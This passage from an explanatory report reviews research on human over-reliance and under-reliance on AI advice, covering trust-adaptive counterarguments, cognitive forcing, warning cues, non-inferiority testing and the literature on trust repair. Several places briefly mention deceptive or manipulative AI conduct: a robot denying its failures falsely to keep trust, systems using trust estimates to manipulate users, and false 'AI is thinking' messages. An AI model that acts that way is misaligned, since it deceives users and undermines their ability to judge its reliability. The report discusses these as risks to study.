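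On both readings, under-reliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. Where the total fell by 36, over-reliance fell by at most 23, so a drop in under-reliance must account for the rest. Participants in that setting became better at judging the advice, not just more reluctant to accept it. Perhaps the counterargument made them reconsider the question, and some then saw that the AI was right.

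Showing counterarguments every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, participants who always saw counterarguments did worse at moments of high trust than participants who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counterarguments less closely when they always appear.

That explanation is plausible, but the selective group saw fewer counterarguments as well as seeing them at different moments. To find out whether high trust is the right moment, researchers would need a fourth group that saw as many counterarguments as the selective group, but at random moments. Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that the groups' high-trust decisions are comparable, because counterarguments can change later trust ratings and therefore which decisions count as high-trust. People who still rate their trust at 9 after reading several arguments against the AI may differ from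 people who give a 9 without having read any.

The researchers also tested the reverse method, giving an explanation in favour of the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and found that it reduced under-reliance. Participants who received supporting explanations at low trust and counterarguments at high trust were more accurate overall than those who received only one kind or neither, on both the science questions and the diagnoses. The researchers tested this combination only with the AI that stated its confidence accurately.

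### The same method with a real language model

In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each science question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. The most common answer became its advice, and the share of the ten answers that matched it became its stated confidence. If the participant's trust was above 8, the program searched the ten responses for reasoning that led to the other answer and showed it as the counterargument. If trust was below 5, it showed reasoning that supported the advice.

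| Participant's trust | Measure | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Over-reliance at high trust fell by 14 percentage points, a relative drop of about a quarter. Each of the two groups had 30 people, and the researchers report no significance test for the comparison.

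Unlike GPT-4o's counterarguments, these appeared only when the model's ten attempts gave different answers, which tends to happen more often on questions that models get wrong. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the appearance of a counterargument, which was itself a sign of uncertainty. This is an advantage in a product, because users are more likely to see a counterargument when the answer is wrong.

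### How few people the results depend on

A group of 30 people making 30 decisions each produces 900 decisions, but most of them do not count towards the result for high trust. A decision counts only if the AI contradicted the participant when their trust was at 9 or 10, and only wrong advice can reveal over-reliance. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated the rates person by person, leaving out anyone with fewer than three relevant decisions, most groups had fewer than ten people left to measure over-reliance or under-reliance, and most had fewer than five for the total.

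Participants also learned the correct answer after every decision. This may have improved their judgement, and it gave them a better basis for their trust ratings than most users have. Having to rate their trust, however, does not seem to have changed their behaviour. In a separate check, over-reliance was 35 percent among people who gave ratings and 37 percent among those who did not.

The researchers also used the same threshold for every user and every AI, so some ratings of 9 may have been deserved. They acknowledge this and suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's actual reliability.

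### Pauses and other forms of cognitive forcing

A pause gives users time to think but no new information. Srinivasan and Thomason tried one on the science questions, with the AI that stated its confidence accurately. When trust was above 8, participants saw the advice and a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before answering. At these moments, they were more accurate than participants without the pause, and their total inappropriate reliance was lower. A pause is useful to a developer who cannot reliably generate counterarguments, but its benefit has been shown on only one task.

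The pause extends an earlier experiment on cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

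The researchers analysed 199 participants, each of whom used two of six designs. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three used cognitive forcing, which required participants to click to see the suggestion, to answer first and then revise, or to wait 30 seconds, depending on the design. The sixth had no AI.

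| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | 64% | 48% | |
| Followed the whole wrong suggestion, including the replacement | 30% | 26% | |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing lowered over-reliance on the AI's choice of what to remove by 16 points. Over-reliance on its whole suggestion fell by 4 points, which was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who answered without AI.

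Cognitive forcing made participants no more accurate over all questions, as the last row of the table shows, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they removed the right ingredient on about 67 percent of those questions, compared with 72 percent when the suggestion appeared immediately. This supports selective pauses, since a pause at every question may lead people to reject some good advice.

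Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people over-rely less on systems they like less. Their main evidence is that participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. This could also mean that people who accept advice uncritically are happier with it, whatever the design. Even so, companies have a commercial reason to avoid designs that users dislike.

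The benefit may also be uneven, as some people may not use a pause to think. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at removing the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent, respectively.

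### Estimating trust without asking

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the program used a trust rating that each participant had just given. Few chatbot users would put up with a rating form after every answer, so a product would have to estimate trust from what users do and what happens to them.

The researchers tried five ways of doing this, including the AI's accuracy over the last five problems and the difference between its accuracy and the user's. A third method kept a running estimate:

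New estimate = r × latest outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r determines how much the latest problem counts. With r at 0.3 and a starting estimate of 0, two right answers raise the estimate to 0.3 and then 0.51. A wrong answer then lowers it to about 0.06. The fourth method also weighted each outcome by the AI's stated confidence. The fifth was a statistical model that predicted how much trust would change after each problem.

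They fitted the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust that users reported. They measured the detection of high trust with an F1 score, which combines the share of high-trust moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and the best method reached just under 0.5. If 20 of 100 decisions were high-trust moments, a method with that score might give counterarguments at 10 of them, miss the other 10, and give 10 more counterarguments to people who did not need them.

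Estimating a user's trust is the main obstacle to using the method in a product, and it would be harder in real conditions. The running estimates depend on knowing whether each answer was right, information a chatbot seldom has. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that language models could learn to estimate trust from the conversation itself. Someone who writes "are you sure?" is expressing doubt, but a user who copies an answer without comment may trust it completely or plan to check it elsewhere.

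### Reacting to behaviour instead of trust

A designer can avoid part of this problem by watching for unwise reliance. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes at a series of checkpoints, where they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave that to the drone.

The detection rule uses three probabilities: the chance that the drone inspects correctly, the chance that the person does, and the person's own estimate of the drone's chance, which the researchers treat as trust. The rule flags people who expect the drone to do better than they would when it would actually do worse. It treats choosing the automatic inspection as evidence of this expectation, so the only other information the program needs is which of the two is more accurate under current conditions.

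A warning cue appears when someone chooses automatic inspection at a checkpoint where manual inspection would be more accurate, if they also made this mistake at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The rule requires a repeated mistake because a single poor choice could be a slip.

For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the drone was right 90 percent of the time. A thunderstorm then cut its accuracy to 50 percent. Participants had learned beforehand that manual inspections were right about 75 percent of the time, and a display showed the drone's current reliability throughout. One group saw no additional cue, while the other four each received a different one.

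| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea." | 17% | 63% | 72% |

During the storm, measured from the tenth to the fifteenth checkpoint, people who had only the reliability display barely changed their behaviour, even though it showed the drone's decline and they could hear the thunder. The written warning worked best. Only the group with this cue inspected manually significantly more often than the group with no cue. In the warning group, 45 percent of people triggered the warning at the tenth checkpoint, and only 7 percent did at the fifteenth.

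They also became better at telling damaged road from intact road, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38 for the group with no cue. The differences in accuracy were not significant, however. Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time. Losing 40 percent left small groups, which may be less comparable than they were at the start.

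Unlike GPT-4o's counterarguments, the warning appeared only when the person was making the worse choice. That makes it more useful, but it's hard to tell whether the timing or the wording mattered more, because nobody saw the same warning constantly or at random. The warning was also close to an instruction, so people may have obeyed it without changing their estimate of the drone.

Choosing the automatic inspection is also imperfect evidence of trust. The drone worked faster, so someone could distrust it and still use it to save time. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor that reflects how willing they are to do the job themselves. In the storm, participants' manual inspections were right at least 86 percent of the time. If a busy operator had a factor of 0.5, an accuracy of 86 percent would be adjusted to 43, below the drone's 50, and the operator would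 get no warning. The designer would have to decide whether the operator's hurry justifies the extra mistakes.

The rule is easiest to apply where accuracy depends on something a machine can detect, such as fog or poor light. A bank could use it if its software read faded cheques less accurately than its clerks did. The rule is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the developer would have to estimate how well each user could answer each question alone. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another approach, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue.

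### Honest pauses and honest counterarguments

Some of these experiments used false messages. When participants' trust was below 5, Srinivasan and Thomason displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before revealing the advice, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message was meant to reduce under-reliance by raising participants' opinion of the advice, but it improved neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

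The ten-second pause at high trust was different because participants knew they were waiting in order to consider the advice. It worked without deceiving them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the 30-second wait came with the message "AI is processing the image", although the AI was simulated. That wait did not do significantly better than asking people to answer first or to click to see the suggestion, neither of which requires a false message. A developer who wants a pause can write, "You can accept this diagnosis in ten seconds. Until then, compare it with your own."

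Counterarguments can also mislead. A language model that must produce a convincing objection to every answer will do so even when no serious objection exists. On a science question about why water dissolves salts, the correct answer was water's strong polarity, but GPT-4o generated the objection that low pH might also help with some salts. A user could mistake this for real doubt about the answer. Showing only objections that the model generated while working out its answer, as in the experiment with Llama, reduces this risk. The program could also display a message that it found no strong objection.

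Adapting to trust also means showing people different evidence on the same question, so a sceptical doctor gets the case for a diagnosis and a trusting colleague gets the case against it. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system could use its estimate of trust to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that the system estimates their trust. A button that reveals both arguments would also help. If the system depends on users' trust ratings, disclosure could make those ratings less accurate, because a user who knows that a rating of 9 brings a ten-second delay has a reason to report an 8.

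## Testing whether dampening has caused disuse

A pause or counterargument that stops someone from accepting a wrong diagnosis may also lead them to reject the next correct one, and eventually to stop using the system. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study without interventions, under-reliance correlated with trust even more strongly than over-reliance did (−0.74 to −0.90). Averaging inflates these correlations too, but they suggest that lowering trust will usually lead people to reject some good advice, and a test has to measure how much.

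### A test in six steps

1. Assign users at random to the system with the dampening message or to the same system without it. A comparison over time is weaker. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people received risk warnings during their own conversations with ChatGPT or Claude, but everyone started with a period without warnings, so the warnings may not explain all the changes that followed.
2. Include outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong, in roughly the proportion that users will meet. If half the advice in a test is wrong, suspicion pays off far more often than it would in ordinary use.
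3. Measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.
4. Measure final accuracy too, because people who reject wrong advice may replace it with another wrong answer.
5. Record the time each task takes. Someone who redoes all the system's work may make no mistakes but gains nothing from having the system.
6. Return weeks later and count how many people in each group still use the system when they have a choice.

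In a working product, researchers can test users' reliance on the AI with past cases whose answers are now known, or by planting errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes the second method, in which an investigator makes the AI give a bad answer and sees who accepts it. Someone must correct the planted error before it does harm. The drill also needs answers known to be right, because a user who rejects everything would pass a drill made up only of errors.

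Researchers measure under-reliance less often than over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, although 10 used a related measure of how often people switch to correct advice. The definitions also vary. One formula in the review divides the number of rejected correct answers by all disagreements, including those in which the system was wrong. If the system is right in 60 percent of disagreements, someone who rejects its advice in 15 percent of those cases scores only 9 percent. Researchers need to choose a definition before deciding how large a rise in under-reliance they can accept.

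The control group also shows whether over-reliance is a larger problem than under-reliance to begin with. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students who used ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in a real course wrongly relied on themselves more often than on the AI.

### Why "no significant rise" is not enough

Researchers often report that a warning reduced over-reliance "without a significant rise in under-reliance". This means only that chance could explain any rise they saw, which may still be real and large enough to matter.

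For example, a test might have 30 people per group, each of whom receives 20 pieces of correct advice that contradict their first answer. Under-reliance is 15 percent without the warning and 18 percent with it. Corrected for the similarity among each person's decisions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The change is not statistically significant, but the true rise could still be large enough to cancel the warning's benefit. If the true rise were 5 points, a test of this size would miss it nearly three times in four.

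Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a test that found no significant difference. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

### Fixing the largest tolerable rise

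A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the message does unacceptable harm, and requires evidence against it. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest rise in under-reliance they would tolerate. The message passes only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below the margin.

The margin should depend on what the message is expected to achieve. In the earlier example of a warning that lowered over-reliance by 15 points, a 10-point rise in under-reliance would have cancelled the gain in accuracy. A developer who wants to keep at least half of that gain would set the margin at 5 points. With that margin, an ordinary test and a non-inferiority test can lead to different conclusions:

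| Estimated rise in under-reliance | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No significant rise | Tolerable |
| 3 points | −4 to 10 | No significant rise | Inconclusive |
| 2.5 points | 1 to 4 | Significant rise | Tolerable |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Significant rise | Too large |

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, recommends publishing the margin and the reasons for it beforehand. He also argues that researchers who treat a benefit of a certain size as important cannot dismiss a harm of the same size as trivial. If a 5-point fall in over-reliance would justify introducing a warning, researchers need a good reason to dismiss a 5-point rise in under-reliance, such as much less harm per mistake.

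A message that has no effect can pass this test, since people who never notice a warning won't reject more good advice because of it. Axelsson describes the same danger in medical trials, where delivering a treatment carelessly makes it look equivalent to the treatment it is being compared with. The message must therefore also clearly reduce over-reliance.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose that under-reliance is 15 percent without the message and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20 percent. They use a two-sided 5 percent test, which looks for a change in either direction and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula,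 in which p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

Decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. With rates of 0.15 and 0.20, it gives about 900 decisions per group, counting only those in which the system gave correct advice that contradicted the user's first answer.

This figure assumes that all the decisions are independent. In practice, a sceptical person will reject advice again and again, so their twentieth decision adds less information than a first decision from someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of all variation that comes from differences between people. For n relevant decisions per person, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

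Design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 20 relevant decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The test then needs about 2,600 decisions, or 131 people, in each group. Rutterford and colleagues warn that estimates of the correlation are often very uncertain, and it makes a large difference:

| Relevant decisions per person | People per group if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 |
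|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 217 | 253 | 325 |
| 20 | 89 | 131 | 217 |
| 100 | 54 | 99 | 188 |

Collecting more decisions per person reduces the number of people needed, but each added decision helps less. At a correlation of 0.1, a study would need at least about 90 people per group, however many decisions each person made. *Power contours* (2019) recommends plotting power against the number of participants and the number of trials per person, which makes such limits easy to see.

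In the data that Berger and colleagues combined, the AI correctly contradicted the person's first answer in 21 percent of cases. At that rate, each participant would have to make about 95 decisions to produce twenty of these relevant cases.

Few published studies are this large. The experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had an average of 309 participants. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found an average of 232 participants in online studies and 72 in laboratory studies. Researchers divide these totals among two or more groups. An average laboratory study with two groups would have 36 people in each, which is too few if the correlation is 0.1, however many decisions each person made.

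*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) is a fairly typical online experiment. It analysed data from 249 people, who were divided among four conditions and made 16 decisions each. This gave about 62 people per condition, or about 125 per group when comparing halves of the sample. The researchers calculated the sample size carefully, but to detect a moderate effect, not a small one.

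Counting decisions instead of people can make a study look larger than it is. With a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the 900 decisions on science questions in each of Srinivasan and Thomason's groups provide only as much information as about 230 independent decisions.

A non-inferiority test can need even more people. Axelsson notes that many statisticians recommend 90 percent power for it. At that power, with a 5-point margin and 20 relevant decisions per person, the test needs about 156 people per group if the message causes no rise. If the message causes a true rise of 2 points, which is still tolerable, the test needs about 455 people per group to show that the rise is below 5 points. A developer with thousands of users can reach these sample sizes more easily than a university laboratory.

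### What short experiments miss

Very little research follows people for weeks after an attempt to lower their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, and Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measured reliance in a single session. *Safety Nudges* moved closer to ordinary use, but calls for longer field studies to see whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new.

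Researchers could follow users of a dampened system over a longer period. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) did not test dampening, but it reports a follow-up with people a year after they took part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. The researchers contacted them again partly because participants had not reported greater dependence on AI by the end of the five weeks.

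A single session can miss a message losing its effect. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research in which people responded less to a computer security warning each time they saw it, starting with the second. Their attention recovered after a break. A long test of dampening could therefore hide the message from half the users for a few weeks. If they keep catching errors without it, they have learned from it and may no longer need it. If they start catching errors again only when it returns, the message works but they had become used to it.

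Repeating a disclaimer might even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may read a disclaimer as a sign that the system is honest about itself. Under-reliance would then stay low, and a researcher who measured only under-reliance would conclude that the disclaimer was harmless.

Short experiments also miss people who quietly give up, because participants in a paid session keep answering until the end, while a dissatisfied customer stops opening the program. Long studies can miss them too if they measure only the people who remain. Suppose 20 of 100 users abandon a system with a warning and 5 of 100 abandon it without one, and those who stay reject 15 percent of its correct advice in both groups. If the quitters would have received as much correct advice as the others, 32 percent of the correct advice went unused in the warned group, compared with 19 percent in the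 control group. A study that measured only the people who stayed would miss this difference. Axelsson explains why trials should analyse everyone they assigned to a treatment, including those who drop out, and that matters here because abandoning the system is a form of disuse.

The third gap is that the system may improve while the warning stays the same. The warning in the earlier example lowered over-reliance by 15 points and raised under-reliance by 8. When the system was right in 60 percent of disagreements, users gained 1.2 correct decisions per 100 disagreements. If an update raises that share to 85 percent and people react to the warning as before, the same warning makes them lose about 4.5.

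Researchers could test in one session how quickly people stop believing an outdated warning. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system's reliability rose from 60 to 80 percent for some participants. Researchers could repeat it with an old warning still on the screen. Developers can also record which version of the system each warning describes, and revise or remove the warning when they replace that version.

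### Visual attention as a sign of healthy distrust

Acceptance rates don't show whether a person who followed wrong advice had doubts about it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, looked for signs of such doubts in visual attention. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful attitude that stops short of rejecting the system.

In the main experiment, 51 students saw pairs of geometric forms that a supposed AI had classified. The two forms flickered at the same moment or up to a tenth of a second apart, and the students judged which had flickered first. Over many trials, these judgements show how people divide their attention between the forms and how much they can process in total.

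Wrong classifications did not draw extra attention, but they did reduce total capacity slightly, from 112 flickers per second when both classifications were right to about 106 when both were wrong. The evidence for this reduction was weak. In an earlier experiment with 32 students, the easier of two forms received about 55 percent of the attention. The researchers had expected the harder form to receive more, but time pressure may explain the result.

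Peters and colleagues conclude that neither measure clearly indicates healthy distrust. They also let students postpone some judgements, but only 12 did. Postponing would have been a more direct sign of doubt. For now, a developer will learn more by recording whether users open a source or compare a figure with the original.

### From results to a decision

The table assumes that the researchers fixed the margin in advance and counted people who stopped using the system.

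| Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Other results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Any rise is clearly within the margin | Accuracy improves, and time and continued use are acceptable | Keep the message, and test it again after each major update |
| Falls | The confidence interval crosses the margin | Accuracy seems to improve | Keep it on trial only, and test more people |
| Does not change | Does not change | Few users remember the message | Reword it or move it |
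| Falls, then returns to its old level | Any rise is clearly within the margin | The effect comes back after a break | Reword it, vary its appearance or show it less often |
| Falls for some users or kinds of output | Rises too far for others | The developer can identify the cases in which it helps | Target the message at those cases |
| Falls | Rises too far after the system improves | The message gives an old error rate | Reword it with the new rate, or withdraw it if over-reliance is no longer a problem |
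| Falls | Any rise is within the margin among people who stay | Many more people abandon the system than in the control group | Withdraw it, unless a targeted version keeps them |
| Does not change | Rises too far | Accuracy falls | Withdraw it |

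## Why researchers study trust repair more than dampening

Trust repair is an established subject in research on robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a growing number of studies and cites a review of the four main methods: apologies, denials, promises and explanations. *AI Apology* (2024) reviews research on apologies alone. Results often conflict, and *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) proposes an explanation.

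Trust dampening seems to have no literature under its own name comparable to that on trust repair. In *Overtrusting Robots*, Aroyo and colleagues (2021) drew on a workshop at a robotics conference and found little research on what happens when people trust robots too much. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a rare experiment designed to build, dampen, violate and repair trust within a single interaction, but its list of five methods to test names trust repair and not dampening.

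### What the counts show

No review seems to have counted studies of repair against studies of dampening. The available figures suggest an imbalance, but they measure other things.

De Visser and colleagues list fifteen methods of trust repair and six of dampening, but these counts don't measure how much research exists on each. Five of the repair methods are variants of the apology and three are variants of the denial, so grouping the variants leaves nine repair methods. Their table cites earlier work for four of the fifteen repair methods and two of the six dampening methods, which is about the same share. They also list nine transparency methods, such as conveying uncertainty, and suggest that transparency can support both repair and dampening.

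Peters and Scharlau report that only 14 percent of studies on appropriate trust consider distrust. They take the figure from *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), which examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. In the review, the 14 percent, or about nine papers, refers to work on the whole range of trust problems, including overtrust, undertrust and distrust, though the wording could also mean only papers that try to foster trust and distrust together.

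On either reading, the figure covers only one of four categories of method, so some of the other 86 percent of papers may also address overtrust. Cognitive forcing and training about a system's shortcomings can both reduce over-reliance, for example, but Mehrotra and colleagues put them in another category, which accounts for 21 percent of the papers.

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) survey research on explainable AI, which develops ways to show users why a system produced an output. They conclude that much of this research stresses preventing disuse and neglects overtrust. This is a judgement from reading the literature, not a count, but they can cite how researchers describe their aims.

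### When higher trust counts as success

An explanation can help a user recognise a right answer or a wrong one. Many researchers nevertheless expect explanations to increase trust, an assumption that Kastner and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis. Visser and colleagues illustrate it with LIME, an early and popular method of explaining a model's predictions. LIME's developers showed that an explanation could reveal that a model had relied on a false causal connection, which is a reason to reject its output. But in describing the general benefit of explanations, they emphasised getting people to trust and use machine learning.

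Repair experiments can have the same bias. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people oversee a delivery robot while doing another task. Participants could let the robot deliver on its own or control it themselves. After a failure, long explanations were best at restoring trust, while denial was best at preventing its loss. If preserving trust is the only goal, a robot should deny its failures, even when the denial is false. However, the researchers hope to use their model to adjust trust in real time, which could include lowering it.

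Incomplete recovery of trust can also reflect good judgement by the user, even though it can look like a shortcoming of the repair method. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that none of the methods tested fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations. A robot that keeps failing may deserve a lower rating for ability, and an apology that fully restored that rating could leave people overtrusting the robot.

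The same behaviour can count as success in one experiment and as a problem in another. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust during a violation than when it did so afterwards. The paper treats this as support for well-timed repair. In Robinette and colleagues' evacuation experiment, people followed a robot even after it had guided them badly, and the researchers treated this as overtrust. Whether it is sensible to follow a robot depends on where it is leading people, which a count of followers doesn't record.

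Researchers tend to treat trust as the goal. This is the best-supported explanation for why they study trust repair more than dampening, because the tendency appears in their stated aims and measures. It is still hard to tell how much of the imbalance it caused. Commercial incentives may reinforce the tendency, but academic researchers could adopt the same goal without them.

### Visible failures and borrowed apologies

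A repair experiment naturally starts with a robot's mistake. People lose trust, and the researchers test whether an apology or some other response restores it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), for example, a robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable.

Overtrust gives no such signal. Someone who accepts every answer may look like a satisfied user until a wrong answer does harm. This could explain why companies and researchers notice lost trust sooner, but it explains less well what researchers study in the laboratory. Experimenters often simulate the AI and decide in advance when it will be wrong, so they know which answers people should reject. Bahner and colleagues could study excessive reliance on their spacecraft aid because they controlled its failures.

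Dampening experiments may also be less attractive because their results are harder to interpret. A researcher can report a rise in trust after an apology as successful repair, even if it isn't clear that the robot deserved more trust. But if trust falls after a warning, the researcher has to ask whether people have started rejecting good advice. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture without evidence about how researchers choose their projects.

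There is better evidence that researchers borrowed repair methods from studies of people. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) traces apologies, denials, explanations and promises to research on human relationships. These methods were ready to use, and an experimenter could have a robot speak the words. But Gottman's work on couples included dampening as well as repair, and de Visser and colleagues borrowed both at once, so the availability of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps repair spread more easily because apologising is familiar, whereas people rarely try to make others trust them less.

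Questionnaires are a less convincing explanation. Visser and colleagues report that the most common questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores for those five and combine them with the rest into a single trust score. This is good evidence that they seldom examine distrust separately, but it explains little about the neglect of dampening, because a single score can measure decreases in trust as well as increases.

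### The same work under other names

Much of the apparent gap may come from the word "dampening". According to Mehrotra and colleagues, early studies of computer decision aids found that people followed advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. Researchers called this problem automation bias or complacency, and later over-reliance, and they continued to work on preventing it under those names. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing as a remedy for over-reliance, while Bahner and colleagues described their training as a way to reduce misuse.

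Other experiments lower trust as part of trust calibration. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which a car gave encouraging messages to drivers who trusted it too little and warnings to those who trusted it too much. The messages raised trust in the first group, lowered it in the second, and shortened the periods of miscalibrated trust by about 40 percent. In another project, a system told users that they were spending less time than expected reading its explanation. Either method could count as dampening when used on someone who trusts the system too much.

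These differences in vocabulary also affect reviews. Mehrotra and colleagues searched for terms such as "over-trust" and "trust calibration", but not "over-reliance", "automation bias" or "complacency". Their search could therefore have missed a study that tested a remedy for excessive trust but used only those other words. Their review did include the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but that doesn't show how many similar studies the search missed.

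In research on AI advice, the imbalance may even be reversed, since more of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured over-reliance than under-reliance. The shortage of papers on "dampening" therefore does not show that researchers have neglected the danger of accepting wrong advice.

The objection is weaker for trust itself. Like a lockout, an enforced wait can reduce over-reliance without changing people's general opinion of the system, and they may go back to accepting whatever they see once the designer removes the wait. To find out whether trust has fallen, researchers need to measure trust as well as reliance and observe people after the intervention ends.

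Researchers have also done little work on the situations for which de Visser and colleagues originally proposed dampening, when a machine makes a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody notices. Shaw and Nave's feedback came close because it revealed errors that participants might otherwise have missed, but it came from the experimenters, together with a bonus for accuracy. A direct test would have the machine itself say that its last answer was wrong, or right only by chance, and compare participants' later decisions with those of people who were told nothing.

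Few studies therefore test how to lower excessive trust and keep it at a suitable level. There is more research on how to stop people from accepting wrong output, but most of it uses other labels. A review that searches only for "trust dampening" and not for those labels will miss many of the experiments most useful for designing a dampening method.

### Distrust alongside trust

Peters and Visser think the field also needs a different idea of distrust. The field's definition of trust, taken from Mayer and colleagues, applies whether or not one can monitor the other party, so it leaves out the ability to find reasons not to rely on a system.

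Peters and Visser propose treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions. On this view, low trust is a lack of confidence, while distrust involves active suspicion or vigilance. Someone can have little of either, perhaps because they have no opinion of the system, or a good deal of both, and so use the system willingly while checking it for errors. The idea comes from Lewicki and colleagues, who described work relationships in which people pursue opportunities while watching for risks.

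If this is right, a designer could try to raise distrust without lowering trust. People would keep using a helpful system but check its output more carefully, which might avoid the disuse that general warnings can cause.

A single score can hide the difference between a vigilant user and an indifferent one. Suppose people rate each statement in the 12-item questionnaire from 1 to 7. A vigilant user gives 6 to all seven statements about trust and all five about distrust. Reversing the distrust ratings turns them into 2s, so the average is 4.3. An indifferent user who gives 4 to everything averages 4.0, which is almost the same, although only the vigilant user reports much suspicion.

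Visser and colleagues cite some evidence for treating trust and distrust as separate. Spain and colleagues statistically analyzed answers to this questionnaire and found that they fitted separate but related factors for trust and distrust. Studies of online banking and shopping also found that the two could coexist. In experiments by Posten and Gino, distrust improved memory, and in one study people in a trust condition were more willing to accept misinformation.

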